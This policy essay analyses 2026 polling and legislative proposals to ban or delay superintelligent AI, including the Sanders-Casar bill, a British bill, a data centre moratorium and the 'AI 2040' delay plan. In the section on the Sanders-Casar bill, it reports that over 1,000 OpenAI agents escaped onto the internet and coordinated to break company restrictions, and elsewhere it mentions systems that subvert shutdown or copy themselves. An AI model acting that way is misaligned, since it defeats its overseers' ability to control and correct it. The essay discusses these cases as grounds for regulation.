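Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports a newer survey by the firm that conducted the 2025 one. At the end of September 2026, the firm asked 1,000 registered voters about AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything, and 58% opposed companies building it. The drop from 64% a year earlier doesn't show that people are less worried, because the earlier figure included people who would allow superhuman AI once it was safe, some of whom may not think of themselves as opponents. In the new survey, 61%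 thought that humans would keep little or no control over such AI.

Pew Research Center also found in February that 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). An AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September put the figure at 64%, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). AP-NORC uses a panel recruited by random sampling, while the AI Policy Institute relies on people who sign up to online panels. The AP-NORC result therefore suggests that worry about AI isn't confined to people who volunteer for surveys.

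People can think AI is moving too fast without wanting a ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that the network's September poll found Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The parties also differ more over speed than over superintelligence. In AP-NORC polling, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly.

Some early restrictions attract support for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. In another Associated Press poll, described by Common Dreams, about 60% of voters supported limits on new data centres, regardless of party, and many worried about water supplies and electricity prices. Such limits would restrict computing long before anyone built a superintelligence. They could bring in supporters whom a campaign against superintelligence alone would miss, though those supporters might be satisfied if the data centres were built elsewhere.

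### China and other costs

Most voters preferred careful AI development in a poll that mentioned China, although critics of an early trigger expect support to fall once voters think about China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that about 8 in 10 registered voters in the Fox News poll preferred careful development to manage the risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that about 8 in 10 adults in an AP-NORC survey thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same of competing with China.

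Mentioning China doesn't make most voters want faster AI development. But American companies could develop AI carefully and still stay ahead, whereas Castro's objection to the Sanders and Casar bill is that America would stop while China carried on. A poll on that objection would have to ask whether people would still support a ban if China refused to join.

Before giving their views on shared international safety standards, voters in the June survey read that such agreements could slow American progress while China continued without restrictions. They still supported the standards by 55% to 26%, and Republicans did so by 49% to 33%. The overall result was one of the weakest for any safety measure in the survey. In another question, 71% said keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and "maintaining America's strategic advantage" mattered more than giving developers freedom to innovate.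 Both opponents of an American freeze and supporters of export controls could cite that result.

The other drawbacks the AI Policy Institute mentioned were general, such as red tape and slower innovation. Voters might react differently if they heard that their own AI tools would stop improving, or that new medicines might arrive years later. Most people in the 2025 survey opposed expert-level AI even after thinking about curing diseases. But they had also thought about mass unemployment and AI systems acting together without humans, so the survey doesn't show how they would respond to an advertisement about cancer.

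Opponents of expert-level AI may also lose less from an early ban than other people would, or notice the loss less. Bryson Gillette found that 30% of them had never used an AI tool, while 40% of those who wanted development to go ahead used one every day. As more people rely on agents at work, an early ban could personally affect some current opponents. Others may lose work to those agents and support the ban more strongly.

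### How much voters care

Polls give equal weight to people who would change their vote over AI and people who hadn't thought about it until they were asked. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) shows that the second group is probably large. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but didn't rank AI that high, and only about 2% did both.

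Poll results on extinction also depend on the wording. Politico reported that 63% of Americans see a risk that AI could destroy humanity, but that total includes people who called the risk "moderate". Jain's poll counted only people who thought extinction likely, and found 27%. The lower figure is probably closer to the share who would treat the matter as urgent, though supporters of a ban will quote the higher one.

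A legislator has little reason to care whether a ban has 64% or 56% support if hardly anyone will base their vote on it. The companies that would lose their next models will care a great deal and can spend money on campaigns. Neither party has much of an advantage on AI to defend. Labow reports that 23% of adults trust the Democrats more on AI, 21% trust the Republicans more and 39% trust neither.

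Public support can change quickly. Jain compares AI to abortion, where polls taken before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* failed to show how badly the decision would hurt Republicans in 2022. People reacted once they saw the consequences. His own poll may show an early sign of the same reaction to AI. For most industries, voters opposed a ban on automation. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI so far.

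If people's support for limits on AI depends on what they have experienced, support for an earlier trigger may grow more over time than support for a ban on superintelligence alone. A programmer who loses his job to an AI agent may support limits on agents, whatever he thinks about extinction. The public won't experience superintelligence until it exists, so a campaign against it has to rely on predictions or on incidents with weaker systems. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with Jain, worries that it would take a crisis to make voters care. A crisis could raise support for either trigger, but waiting for one would leave less time in which the later trigger could still work.

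### An experiment that would isolate the trigger

To measure how much support an earlier trigger loses, a pollster has to change only the trigger. The 2025 survey showed everyone both descriptions, which may have encouraged people to draw a distinction they wouldn't have made otherwise. The June 2026 survey kept the trigger fixed and changed the alternative. A better experiment would show each person only one ban, chosen at random.

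One version of the poll could test three triggers: superintelligence, AI systems that do AI research without human direction, and systems more capable than today's. Every ban would carry the same penalties and end under the same conditions. Half of the people who saw each ban would choose between it and no new regulation, and the other half between it and mandatory safety standards. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 64% and 56%, the pollster would need about 585 people in each of the six groups, or roughly 3,500 in all, and somewhat more to allow for weighting.

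The wording would need care, because descriptions of different triggers can differ in how alarming they sound. A description of superintelligence that mentions extinction should not be compared with one of AI research that mentions only faster software. A compute threshold would be harder to include, because few voters have a view on 10²⁵ operations, and any plain-language description would suggest how dangerous such a model is.

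After recording the first answers, the pollster could tell some people, again at random, that China had refused to join, tell others that the ban would delay new medical treatments by three years, and then ask everyone to choose again. A last question could ask whether they would vote against a candidate they otherwise liked over this issue, which would help separate firm supporters from people who were just being agreeable. The experiment would be worth repeating outside the United States, since all the polls above are American and a treaty would need support elsewhere.

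If safety standards beat all three bans by similar margins, campaigners would lose little support by choosing an earlier trigger. But if the ban on superintelligence won 55% against standards, while the ban on anything beyond today's systems stayed at 21%, the ratio of their support would be about 2.6 instead of 1.14. Even if support alone decided adoption, the earlier ban would then have to be more than two and a half times as likely to work to be the better choice.

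## What happened when proposals reached legislatures and AI companies

Several proposals reached legislators or AI companies in 2026, and some of them would have restricted AI that people already use. Their reception is a stronger test of support than a poll, because a voter gives up nothing by telling a pollster she supports a ban, while a legislator who sponsors one has to defend every clause and an AI company that endorses a limit may later have to obey it. However, there are only a few of these proposals, and they differ in many ways besides the trigger.

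### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, announced this bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September with Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

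They cited accidents from that summer. In July, more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The same release quotes earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their models outran their safeguards, and says none has taken meaningful steps to keep its word. OpenAI did temporarily pause some training, as Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* reports, but no law required it to.

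The bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. It would also pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that any company building or selling advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. The department would monitor systems for dangerous capabilities throughout their lives and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban.

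Tying the end of the pause to staffing gives the president a lot of control over how long it lasts. A president who disliked the pause could quickly fill the department with people who would write weak rules, while one who wanted a permanent halt could leave a few posts empty.

An individual who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, it would have to dissolve, lose its charter and permanently stop doing business.

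These penalties deal with one of Katalina Hernandez's complaints about European AI law, that a large company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business, because they include dissolving the company. But harsher penalties make it more important that people can tell what the law forbids, especially since the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). An engineer who knew there was a serious risk and went ahead could break the law without meaning to build anything illegal.

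### How the definition changed in September

The sponsors described the forbidden system differently in each document they released.

| Document | Level of ability | Breadth | Other systems covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press release, 3 September | "Surpass human intelligence" | Not given | Those able to overthrow governments, or with abilities such as subverting shutdown commands |
| Summary, 3 September | "Match or exceed" human performance | "A broad range of domains or tasks" | Those able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity |
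| Press release, 23 September | "Exceeds" human performance | "Most domains" | Those able to destroy or disempower humanity |
| Bill text, as Stan describes it | Beats human performance | Most domains or tasks | Those able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment |

In less than three weeks, Sanders and Casar moved their bill's superintelligence trigger from roughly expert-level AI to something beyond it. The summary they released on 3 September would probably have banned a model that equals human experts in eight fields out of ten and beats them in the other two, because the model matches people across a broad range of fields. The bill as introduced probably wouldn't ban that model as superintelligence, because it exceeds experts in only two fields. The sponsors may only have been correcting a loose summary, since the press release issued the same day as the summary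 already said "surpass".

The September wording is still less strict than the definition in the 2025 statement. The statement requires superintelligence to outperform "all humans", while the release reprinted in the Orlando Advocate refers only to "human cognitive performance". A court might apply the ban much sooner if it took this to mean the performance of the average adult rather than the best specialists. Today's strongest models already outperform most adults at mathematics and programming, though that falls short of outperforming them in most domains.

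### The list of precursors

The bill's third prohibition covers much more present-day AI than its definition of superintelligence does. The bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, and gives six examples. According to Reason, nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one of them, and even purely in-house use counts as deployment. Covering in-house use avoids the gap Hernandez found in the EU's AI Act.

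The bill's list of six capabilities starts with "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and includes getting round restrictions to hack into computers. In their September release, the sponsors said that today's models can already do both. Reason concludes that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw AI that the leading companies develop now.

The sponsors could reply that a model which writes code for a researcher hasn't automated the research. On Anthropic's own scale, all the work it measured in August involved humans. But the words "greatly accelerate" make that defence difficult, because METR estimates that Anthropic's models now improve 1.9 times as fast, mostly because of AI. Reason accepts that whether this counts as "greatly" is arguable, but a prosecutor would have a reasonable case that it does.

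The precursor clause also defines illegal systems by what they can do, regardless of who owns them or how they are used. A web designer's coding agent may be able to speed up AI research even if she only uses it to repair online shops. If courts read the clause literally, she would possess an illegal system. The bill's pause is mostly a freeze, but this clause would require a large rollback unless developers could remove the forbidden abilities and leave the rest of the model intact. The sponsors want the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so they may expect this to be possible. But removing a good coding agent's ability to help with AI research would be hard, because so much of that research is ordinary programming.

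The bill's reception is difficult to interpret because someone who supports or opposes it may have any of several parts in mind. Its title and first definition are about superintelligence, its pause is based on a compute threshold, and its precursor clause would apply to systems already on the market.

### Who endorsed the bill and who opposed it

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly, and that nobody should gamble on it. Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind and was speaking only for himself, thinks the current path will most likely end in an existential catastrophe.

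Eleven months earlier, Max Tegmark had described an employee of a top AI company who wouldn't sign even the 2025 statement because he feared for his career. Cerón Uribe and Scholz publicly endorsed a bill that could pause their employers' main projects and send colleagues to prison. So at least a few insiders have supported a proposal even though it affects present-day AI. But both justified their support by talking about superintelligence. Scholz said that "a ban on superintelligence development" would be a good thing, and that is the part of the bill people find easiest to defend. Their statements don't show whether either would have endorsed the precursor clause by itself.

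President Trump opposes slowing AI at all. The day before Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, he told the United Nations General Assembly that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". In the same speech he announced that American government documents would now call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake. Common Dreams took this as a sign that he didn't know superintelligence means something different from AI, so he may only have been promising to encourage AI in general. He would presumably oppose a ban whether it applied to superintelligence or to earlier capabilities.

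His party controlled Congress when the sponsors introduced the bill, and the Los Angeles Times considered it unlikely to pass. Other critics object to the harm the bill would do. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation fears it would hurt medicine and productivity, and Reason, a libertarian magazine, also mocks the idea that saving humanity requires a new cabinet department.

Milder proposals attracted members of both parties. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that earlier in September a bipartisan group of ten House members had asked their leaders to speed up existing bills on AI oversight, citing the same escapes by AI agents that Sanders cites. Ten is a small fraction of the House's 435 members, and asking for a faster vote commits them to very little. Still, some Republicans responded to the escapes by asking for oversight,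 while the ban's two sponsors were both from the left. The White House preferred voluntary measures. In June, Trump signed an order under which AI developers can choose to share new models with the government before release.

### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the British parliament shortly before the American bill appeared. The campaign group ControlAI drafted Sobel's bill. Out-Law reports that it would create new criminal offences, punishable by large fines or imprisonment, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban.

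In his speech, Sobel praised AI's benefits for science and medicine and said that superintelligence is different because it would be "an entity in its own right", able to improve itself, copy itself and resist shutdown. The bill's definition depends on whether a system could damage national security by getting round the authorities, not on how intelligent it is.

This wording could apply earlier or later than the American definition. It would not cover a system that exceeded people at every kind of science but could not evade the police. A much narrower system that was extremely good at hacking might be covered if it could stop the authorities from doing their jobs. A regulator would have to judge that ability without testing it on a real government.

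Like its American counterpart, the bill covers more than the system it defines. It would also monitor and curtail precursors to superintelligence. The essay that Leahy and Alfour wrote for ControlAI proposes restricting precursors only through international agreements. Monitoring is broadly consistent with that position, but curtailing precursors in Britain before other countries agree to do the same is not.

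Private members' bills very rarely become law, whatever their subject, because parliament gives them little time and the government usually doesn't support them. If this bill fails, that will be little evidence that its trigger was the problem.

### The data centre moratorium

On 25 March 2026, a little over five months before he announced the superintelligence ban, Sanders introduced a bill to stop the construction of AI data centres. He was its only sponsor, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would bar companies from starting or continuing to build new AI data centres or upgrade existing ones.

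The bill's definition covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale. It also covers sites that draw more than 20 megawatts and have the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI chips typically need. Companies could keep running existing data centres and training models in them. The bill would slow AI by limiting the supply of computing, but it wouldn't prohibit any particular model. A company with enough chips already installed could in principle build superintelligence without violating the bill.

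The moratorium would end only after Congress passed other laws and expressly lifted it. Those laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, prevent AI from displacing workers, and share the industry's wealth with the public. New data centres couldn't raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and would need the consent of nearby communities. A separate clause would ban exports of AI chips to countries without comparable laws.

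Some of this has little to do with superintelligence, but the bill's findings quote the 2025 statement's call to prohibit it, alongside the 2023 letter's call for a pause. A senator thus used the 2025 statement to support stopping construction, although some signatories wanted to ban only superintelligence. Johnnie Moore, the evangelical leader who signed the statement but wants powerful AI tools to arrive quickly, might reasonably object.

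Sanders began calling for a moratorium in late 2025. Axios reported, without naming them, that most Democrats asked about it at the time rejected it. By the autumn of 2026 the idea had supporters in both parties. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was leading a moratorium bill in the House. Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate nominee in Michigan, backed a one-year moratorium, and Stacy Garrity, the Republican nominee for governor of Pennsylvania, supported a pause. Amy Acton, the Democratic candidate for governor of Ohio, wanted a "conditional moratorium". New York had passed a one-year moratorium on the largest data centres.

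Limits on data centre construction won over Republican candidates within about a year, even though they take effect long before superintelligence. This suggests that support doesn't simply fall as a trigger moves earlier. The most likely reason is that people object to having data centres near their homes. Axios cites a Fox News poll in which 70% of voters opposed an AI data centre in their own community. Residents who help to block one can keep using the same chatbot, because the company can build somewhere else.

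Most of the politicians who changed their minds supported something smaller than Sanders had proposed. A one-year pause in a single state doesn't require Congress to reorganise the economy before the pause ends, and it probably wouldn't slow AI much. The proposal gained supporters partly because the smaller version would have far less effect on AI development.

### What the companies were willing to endorse

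In July 2026, AI company employees asked in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, for the means to slow automated AI development. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, although the heads of the leading American AI companies had all declined to sign the 2025 statement against superintelligence. Both companies therefore supported a request about automated AI research, which they do every day, but not a ban that would apply only later, at superintelligence, the latest possible trigger.

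The request was for an ability to slow down, and it didn't commit either company to doing so. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research in August. Because the endorsement left both companies free to continue such work, it is weak evidence that they would accept a law against it.

The endorsement may still have been sincere. A company that slows down alone expects to lose customers to its rivals, so it has a reason to want them all to slow down together. The findings in the data centre bill quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as "absolutely in favor of trying" if other countries also slowed. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries had paused too. A binding law would meet the part of his condition that concerns American companies. The companies'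 response to a bill that banned only automated research, for all of them, would show how sincere the July endorsement was.

### Sanders, Bannon and the presidential hopefuls

Sanders and Steve Bannon headlined the Pro-Human Assembly, a forum in Washington on 15 September where AI researchers, company insiders and legislators also spoke. Sanders told the audience that Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties, Common Dreams reports. He and Bannon were already united in opposing data centres.

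Eight days later, Sanders introduced his bill with a fellow progressive. The alliance between left and right has so far produced joint appearances much more readily than joint legislation. Appearing together committed neither Sanders nor Bannon to the other's policies, and Bannon has no vote in Congress.

Sanders's own side was also cautious. Before the midterm elections, Axios asked nearly 20 Democrats who might run for president in 2028 whether they supported his demand that AI companies "stop building machines that humans cannot control". None embraced a halt, and about half didn't reply, including Kamala Harris, Gavin Newsom and Pete Buttigieg. Only Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, came close to criticizing the idea, saying, "A pause is fine — but then what?"

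Ocasio-Cortez's answer is the most useful for judging what should trigger a ban. Her chief of staff pointed to her leadership on the data centre moratorium but wouldn't comment on halting AI technology. Representative Ro Khanna backed a pause on data centres in three states and didn't directly address the halt. Party and timing can't explain the difference, because the same politicians answered both questions at the same time. They were comfortable with an early limit on data centres, which voters resent for local reasons, but much less comfortable with a limit that would stop AI models from improving.

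The hopefuls' silence doesn't show that they opposed the idea, and almost none of them attacked it. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, whom Axios includes among them, came close to supporting a pause in a video he posted in September. He wanted to "pump the brakes on frontier AI development" until there were rules, including mandatory safeguards and testing. Others chose regulation without a pause. Newsom signed an order to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies, and Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan of his own. Regulation without a pause was probably the safer choice for a candidate, since many voters prefer safety standards to a ban when pollsters offer both.

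### After the midterms

Sanders and Casar had wanted their bill to be a top priority for Democrats if the party retook Congress on 3 November. In mid-November it was still only a proposal. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

Trump would have kept his veto whatever the result on 3 November. Overriding it takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Until at least January 2029, when Trump's term ends, a ban therefore needs either his signature or votes from a large number of Republicans.

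Casar's plans for the new Congress seem to take this into account. Within days of the election, he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). Reason reported that in an interview released on 11 November, he proposed a "skinny bill" aimed only at RSI and said it might even win Republican support. He described it as a limit to keep until people have the situation under better control.

Casar has therefore chosen to shrink the bill but keep its trigger earlier than superintelligence. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence alone would expect the opposite, since they think a ban that triggers as late as possible is the easiest to pass. Casar evidently thinks a Republican might vote against self-improving AI but not for a new cabinet department. He could be right, because in the Future of Life Institute's February poll, a ban on a list of dangerous abilities that included self-improvement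 had slightly more support than a ban on superintelligence.

He hasn't yet settled what such a law would prohibit. When the interviewer asked how it would work, he pointed to the September bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. If he copies the precursor clause, the skinny bill would keep the part of the old bill that prohibits the most AI, and AI companies would have as much reason to fight it as before.

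### How much of this the trigger explains

These cases differ in more than their triggers. The superintelligence ban also included a new department, a pause and prison penalties, and the moratorium included conditions about union jobs. A Republican could have rejected either bill for those reasons, or because Sanders wrote it, regardless of when it would take effect.

Trump's opposition lowers the chances of every ban, so it is less relevant to the choice of trigger than it seems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Congress had a 40% chance of passing a ban on superintelligence alone and a 20% chance of passing one on automated research, and that Trump had a 5% chance of signing either. The bans would then have a 2% and a 1% chance of becoming law, so the first would still be twice as likely, as it would be under a president who signed everything. His opposition matters to the choice of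 trigger only if he would sign one ban and not the other, or if waiting for a new president would use up the time in which a ban on superintelligence alone could still work.

Timing also explains a good deal of the difference in support. Most Democrats rejected the data centre moratorium when it was new, but candidates from both parties backed versions of it within about a year. The superintelligence bill had been public for two months when Americans voted in November. Comparing its support then with the moratorium's would be unfair, because the moratorium had been public for much longer and had been helped by a summer of angry town meetings.

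The remaining case that the trigger matters is modest and rests mostly on Ocasio-Cortez, Khanna and the companies. They accepted early limits that burdened someone else or bound nobody, but held back when a proposal would have stopped the improvement of AI models itself. Only a few employees went further and endorsed a bill that would do this, at some risk to their careers. They are the best evidence that a ban can keep support even if it applies to present-day AI.

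Casar's skinny bill could be a better test of whether the early trigger deterred Republicans, if he removes the department and keeps the trigger. If Republicans who ignored the September bill sponsor the new one, the trigger probably wasn't what deterred them. If they refuse, it will be hard to tell whether they object to the trigger or to Casar.

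## Whether one law can name superintelligence and act earlier

After the midterms, Casar proposed keeping one early limit and dropping most of his bill. Others who want early action would keep superintelligence in the law, because opposition to it unites a broad coalition, but would add a provision that takes effect sooner. The main designs differ in whom they would burden first.

| Design | Forbidden on the first day | Who loses first |
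|---|---|---|
| Permanent superintelligence ban with a temporary pause | Superintelligence, and training or changing models above a set size | Leading AI companies and customers waiting for better models |
| Superintelligence ban whose regulator sets earlier limits | Superintelligence only | Nobody with a product on sale, until the regulator acts |
| Compute threshold that spares existing models | New training runs above the limit | Companies planning larger runs, and their future customers |
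| Licences for agents, with narrow tools exempt | Offering an agent without a licence | Users of unlicensed agents, and small developers who can't afford to apply |
| Planned delay | New training runs, while governments negotiate the rules for resuming | The companies in the lead |

The Sanders and Casar bill follows the first design. According to the Los Angeles Times, companies would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems once the pause ended. If the approval rules were weak, the ban on superintelligence would be the only protection left, and regulators would again have to recognise a superintelligence before anyone built it. Legislators could also delete the pause in committee and pass the ban under the same title. Campaigners who think a ban on superintelligence alone comes too late would then have used their political support to win one.

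A ban that lets a regulator set earlier limits would probably hold the coalition together longest, since nobody could tell at first whose products the regulator would restrict. But in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide questions of vast economic and political significance, and a halt to frontier AI would almost certainly be one. Congress would therefore have to say explicitly that the regulator may restrict AI well short of superintelligence, and companies would probably fight that provision as hard as the limits themselves.

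Legislators could instead agree in advance on what would bring the limits into force. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes a similar suggestion from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. People who fear AI and people who think the fear is overblown would choose a set of warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, and agree to consider a slowdown much more seriously if enough of them appeared. Both sides could accept this because each expects events to prove it right. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone would honour the deal, since developers have already passed many supposed red lines with little reaction. A statute would be more binding than an informal promise, though Congress could still repeal it. The choice of signs matters more, because AI could be close to superintelligence well before unemployment reached 25%.

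A compute threshold takes nothing from current customers, but better algorithms gradually weaken it. Its supporters disagree about whether to restrict research as well. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement of its plan for a delay, one reader wants to penalise researchers who share new discoveries, because most of the advances behind today's AI came from open publication. One of the plan's authors replied that this would also make it harder for the public to assess AI's risks. Another commenter would let research continue but severely restrict the supply of chips, and thinks this alone might give a delay of 15 to 30 years. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that MIRI cites, 15 years of research would let the same amount of computation do about 14 million times as much. The commenter's estimate therefore holds only if a chip shortage also slows research, which it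 might, since researchers need chips to test their ideas.

Licensing avoids the need to define superintelligence. In Metaverse Imagen's *Should We Ban Artificial Superintelligence?*, Max Tegmark compares it to the rules for medicines, aircraft and restaurants. An AI company would get a licence only if it could show independent experts that it could control its system. But Scher and colleagues at MIRI argue that nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values, "including regulators". If they are right, a careful regulator would refuse every advanced agent, and licensing would amount to a halt. A less careful regulator would approve agents using tests that miss the danger. And if companies needed a licence only to sell an agent, the rule wouldn't cover the agents they use in-house to build the next model.

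### The plan to delay superintelligence until 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit run by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario in which America and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* describes this scenario, "Plan A", as a recommendation, not a prediction.

The two governments begin by declaring where their AI chips are. The whole world then stops training new models, and inspectors check that the chips only run existing ones, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. After long negotiations, training resumes under new rules. Companies must publish their algorithms and let outsiders examine their models. They keep private the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a secret project could use stolen or published weights to race ahead. The rules also prohibit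 rapid "intelligence explosions" driven by automated AI research, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

AI keeps improving under these rules until the mid-2030s, when it can outperform top human experts. Countries then pause at that level while people and AI systems work on how to control anything smarter. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, say the pause could continue indefinitely if this work doesn't succeed. Plan A therefore has two triggers before superintelligence, one at runaway automated research and one at roughly expert-level AI, but no permanent ban.

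The authors give two main reasons for not recommending a permanent shutdown, which they call Plan S. First, they think it would probably collapse within a decade or so, as the START treaties on nuclear weapons did after about thirty years, and the race would resume in worse conditions. Second, a longer shutdown would give secret projects more time to succeed. Kokotajlo adds that human researchers might need more than a decade to solve alignment without AI help, while a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking a hundred times as fast might do it in a few years. The authors accept that someone should prefer Plan S if they trust a treaty to last and doubt that more capable AI would help much with safety.

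If a treaty lets AI companies keep building data centres, its collapse could be more dangerous. Tom Davidson, in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, compares this to people who stop a fire at the city gates and then fill the city with wooden buildings. Kokotajlo accepts that a renewed race could have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. To reduce this danger, Plan A would make the new chips easy to destroy. China would build its new data centres in Canada, and America would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal broke down, each country could expect its rival to seize its data centres, so it would destroy the chips in them first.

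The halt at expert level may also leave little margin. In the scenario's default forecast, AI takes only two months to get from that level to superintelligence. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post doubts that millions of expert-level systems could work for years without producing superintelligence by accident. The halt depends on inspectors noticing and stopping forbidden research, even when the researchers are AI systems thinking much faster than the inspectors.

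The plan appealed to some people who disagree about nearly everything else in AI policy. Boaz Barak of OpenAI liked its openness. Nate Soares of MIRI called it the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, although he doubts it would work as written. He hopes trying it would produce enough evidence of danger to persuade world leaders to switch to Plan S.

Other reactions depended on whether the critic expected superintelligence at all. The writer Timothy B. Lee found the scenario so implausible that he didn't know where to start. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, supports outside audits of AI companies but calls Plan A's controls a recipe for authoritarianism, and thinks they violate the spirit of the US Constitution's protections for speech and privacy. Maxwell Tabarrok asked what anyone could have learned about making Claude Mythos safe if development had stopped in 2023. That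 is a good objection to a halt at the GPT-4 level, but Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, replied that it lets AI reach the level of top experts before the long pause.

Semafor compares the plan's politics to a fairy tale in which leaders put humanity ahead of self-interest. The authors put the chance of something like Plan A at 5% to 20%, and Kokotajlo thinks it would still carry about a 15% risk of total catastrophe if adopted. Multiplying the chance of adoption by the remaining 85% gives roughly a 4% to 17% chance that governments adopt the plan and it avoids catastrophe.

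The timetable has also become harder to meet. In the scenario, the 2028 presidential election is largely about AI, and the winner acts in 2029. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project published a forecast that the intelligence explosion would happen in 2027. If the forecast is right, a deal in 2029 would come too late.

A planned delay might also lose the coalition that backed the 2025 statement. By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans in the scenario still have jobs, and the rest live on a government dividend. People eventually hand control to AI systems they have come to trust. Unions that want to protect jobs, and religious leaders who object to machines smarter than people, could easily find this worse than a permanent ban. The plan would allow far more AI than MIRI's agreement, but supporters would eventually have to accept superintelligence, which some never would.

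### One coding agent under five rules

Suppose a company wants to sell a new coding agent that repairs websites better than most programmers. Given some chips, it can also design a machine-learning experiment, run it and report the results, although a person still chooses the question. It is worse than an ordinary adult at teaching or running a business. Training the underlying model would take 3 × 10²⁵ operations and would happen after the law takes effect.

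| Rule | Agent repairs a website | Agent runs AI experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 statement's definition of superintelligence | Legal | Legal, unless the project could plausibly produce superintelligence |
| Sanders and Casar's September definition of superintelligence | Legal | Legal |
| Ban on using AI to develop AI | Legal | Illegal, or disputed if a person supervises |
| Compute threshold of 10²⁵ | Illegal | Illegal |
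| Licence | Legal once the regulator approves it | Legal only if the licence covers research |

The agent isn't superintelligent under either definition because it is poor at too many things. But the Sanders and Casar bill would probably still forbid it, through both the pause and the clause on precursors.

The ban on using AI to develop AI is harder to apply. The company would argue that humans are still developing the AI because a person chose the research question. A prosecutor would answer that the agent did everything else. The law would have to specify how much of the work a person must do. If it instead banned any AI capable of developing AI, as Casar's wording in the release reprinted by the Orlando Advocate suggests, a web designer would lose the agent too.

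The compute threshold gives a different result from the other rules whenever a model's training compute is a poor guide to what it can do. If the company found a more efficient method and trained the same agent with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, the agent would be legal under the threshold, even though it would be just as good at AI research. A new chatbot trained with 10²⁶ operations would be illegal even if it couldn't do any research.

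The threshold could also miss the agent's research. Suppose the agent runs a thousand experiments, each using 10²¹ operations. Together they use 10²⁴, the most that MIRI would allow in one training run, but each is a tenth of the size at which MIRI's inspectors would start monitoring. Stopping them would require MIRI's separate restrictions on research.

Banning both superintelligence and the use of AI for AI research would let ordinary users, such as web designers, keep their AI agents and put most of the burden on AI companies. This combination probably offers the best chance of acting early without losing those users' support. It would also be hard to enforce, since anyone with enough chips could use the same agents for forbidden research. Regulators would have to monitor large computing clusters as well as what companies say they are doing.

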